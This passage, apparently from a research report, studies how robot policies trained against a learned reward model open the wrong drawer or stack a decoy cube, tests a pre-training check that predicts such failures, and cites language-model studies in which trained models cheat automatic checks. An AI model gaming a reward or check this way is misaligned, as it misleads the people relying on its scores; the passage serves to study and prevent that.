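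| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.20 | 82.2 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the mean, so training makes both more common and low-scoring failures rarer. Wrong-object failures become more common even when successes rank first, because the added probability comes mostly from rollouts that achieved almost nothing.

The calculation treats each class as if all its rollouts had the same score. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 individual rollouts, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This gave increases of 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. The formula correctly gave an increase for both but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures. These figures are not forecasts, because the team needed the result of training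 to choose β.

Individual trials fit the same account. The team compared the second starting policy with the five policies that Robometer training produced from it, using the same simulated trials. Failures that did not involve the wrong object became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly found that training language models to write code changed how often particular wrong programs appeared among the accepted answers, but not what was wrong with them.

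### How this differs from classical over-optimisation

In classical over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true score rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

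One of their methods generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in true score was close to

d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, which also rose and then fell. In these experiments, penalising KL divergence affected the true score in much the same way as stopping training early.

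More preference data lets a team optimise further, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the safe KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the achievable improvement with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore roughly doubles the safe divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 40%.

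In the drawer task, success and wrong-object failures rose together when training began from the second starting policy, so watching for a drop in success would not have revealed the problem. At four successive checkpoints, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have limited the increase in these failures, but also the gain in success.

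Whether the policy got worse overall depends on how the person weighs successes against wrong-object failures. Suppose a success is worth 1 to them and a wrong-object failure −1. Per 100 attempts, the first starting policy was worth 17.2 − 14.1 = 3.1. After Robometer training it was worth 27.4 − 25.0 = 2.4, and after completion training it was worth 31.1 − 15.7 = 15.4. For this person, Robometer training was slightly harmful even though the success rate rose by about ten points.

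Stronger optimisation against the same reward model can also reduce success. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues left a drawer policy unchanged and trained a small selector to choose one of 24 fixed sets of random numbers that the policy used to generate its actions. In two runs with one learning algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The selector had concentrated on the highest-scoring choices, which mostly led to the wrong drawer.

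Under strong optimisation, the highest scores in a class of rollouts matter more than its mean, so a check based on means can miss a harmful effect. In an invented example, successes are 17% of rollouts and all score 0.64, while wrong-object failures are 14% and other failures are 69%. Nine in ten wrong-object failures score 0.1 and the rest score 1.0, while the other failures all score 0.18. The wrong-object failures have a mean of 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.26, and at β = 1 their share drops slightly, to 13.4%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, their share rises to 74%, because a score of 1.0 has about 37 times the weight of a score of 0.64.

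### The check and its record

Luo and colleagues turned the mean-score rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation trials.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check needed 120 to 512 rollouts in the team's studies, a small fraction of the 5,040 in one training run. A wrong-object failure "competes with" the rollouts whose place it can take. In the drawer task, the team counted all rollouts as competitors.

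In the team's second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so stacks with the decoy took the place of stacks with the target, and the team compared these two outcomes instead of those from the first task. When the decoy was a similar red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The check therefore predicted more stacks with the decoy if the decoy was in that position, and after training they had risen from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the check predicted no increase, and stacks with the decoy disappeared after training.

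The table lists all nine studies. The team made seven of the predictions before training and the two marked with an asterisk after it. "Re-rendered" means a repaired version of Robometer's reward.

| Setting | Reward | Wrong-object mean | Mean of competitors | More wrong-object failures predicted? | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
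| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, similar decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, similar decoy in first position | Robometer | Lower | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
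| Stacking, similar or blue decoy in second position | Robometer | Lower | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, similar decoy in second position | Re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

In the five flagged studies, the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than a correct reward did, and in the other four it produced no more. The chance of getting all seven advance predictions right by guessing is 1 in 128. But the studies share two tasks, a few starting policies and mostly one reward model, so the predictions are not independent tests.

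The accuracy of these predictions also depends on comparing the right behaviors. With the similar decoy in the first position, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 on average, while the mean for all rollouts was 0.34, so comparing the two would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. The team knew to compare decoy stacks with target stacks because it had studied how the starting policy chose a cube, and a team that hadn't done this could make the wrong prediction.

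### Repairing the reward

Wrong-object failures score high because the robot moves the wrong object, so the team turned its test with re-rendered drawer videos into a reward. After each simulated rollout, a program puts the objects the instruction doesn't name back in place before Robometer scores the images. The method doesn't require labels or retraining the reward model.

Policies trained on the re-rendered reward did about as well as those trained on completion. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking placement where Robometer had been most harmful, success rose from 19% to 82% and the policies no longer stacked the wrong object. On the real arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

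One control rendered the images again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the second rendering did not cause the improvement. Another control tested a simpler repair, which set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Training on this reward reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The rule was far too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm.

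Re-rendering can hide side effects that matter. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the images, so the reward can't penalise the accident. The method would also hide necessary work, such as moving a stack of unnamed books to reach the one below. It requires a simulator that can reproduce the scene, although the trained policy can then run on a real robot.

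When outcome labels are available, a success classifier can be used instead. The team trained one on 384 labelled drawer rollouts and used its score to train the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no further benefit.

### What the starting policy doesn't show

Someone has to name the harmful behaviour before the check can test for it. A team that labels only wrong-object failures learns nothing about collisions or spilled nuts. In simulation, a program can apply the labels, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos. Luo and colleagues applied the check to their 120 real-robot trials of the starting policy. Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. This correctly indicated an increase in wrong-object failures, though the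 team already had labels for those trials.

A failure that occurs in 0.5% of rollouts has a 55% chance of not appearing in a sample of 120. Strong optimisation could still make that failure common if its reward is high enough.

Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never shows, and reweighting cannot predict that behaviour. This matters most for a policy that starts from random movements. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on 40 tasks with several reward models. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures had high predicted progress but low true success. A random policy would rarely have produced the behaviour that earned those scores, so people would have had few examples of it to label before training.

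An error in a reward model does no harm if the policy never triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checks for language models, reports that a policy can exploit a consistent false success only if it can reach the trigger. In one case, a false success triggered by "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, triggered by the opening word "Certainly", left the share at 64.3%.

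Larger experiments with language models also suggest that the direction of change is easier to predict than its size. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write several answers to each problem and learn from those that score above the group's average. Before training, the team measured whether, overall, answers that cheated the automatic check scored above or below their group's average. This direction correctly predicted whether cheating would persist or almost disappear in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the team had recorded its prediction in advance. But the size of the measure did not rank training methods correctly. One method had a better value than another throughout training but ended with more cheating (48% compared with 31%). The team has not compared these predictions with a simple baseline.

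Predicting when the harm will appear requires information about the training procedure as well. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to begin cheating in half its answers. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical time for new procedures with an average error of 11%. Fitting a similar simulator for a robot would require several complete training runs, with a person or a program labelling the failures throughout.
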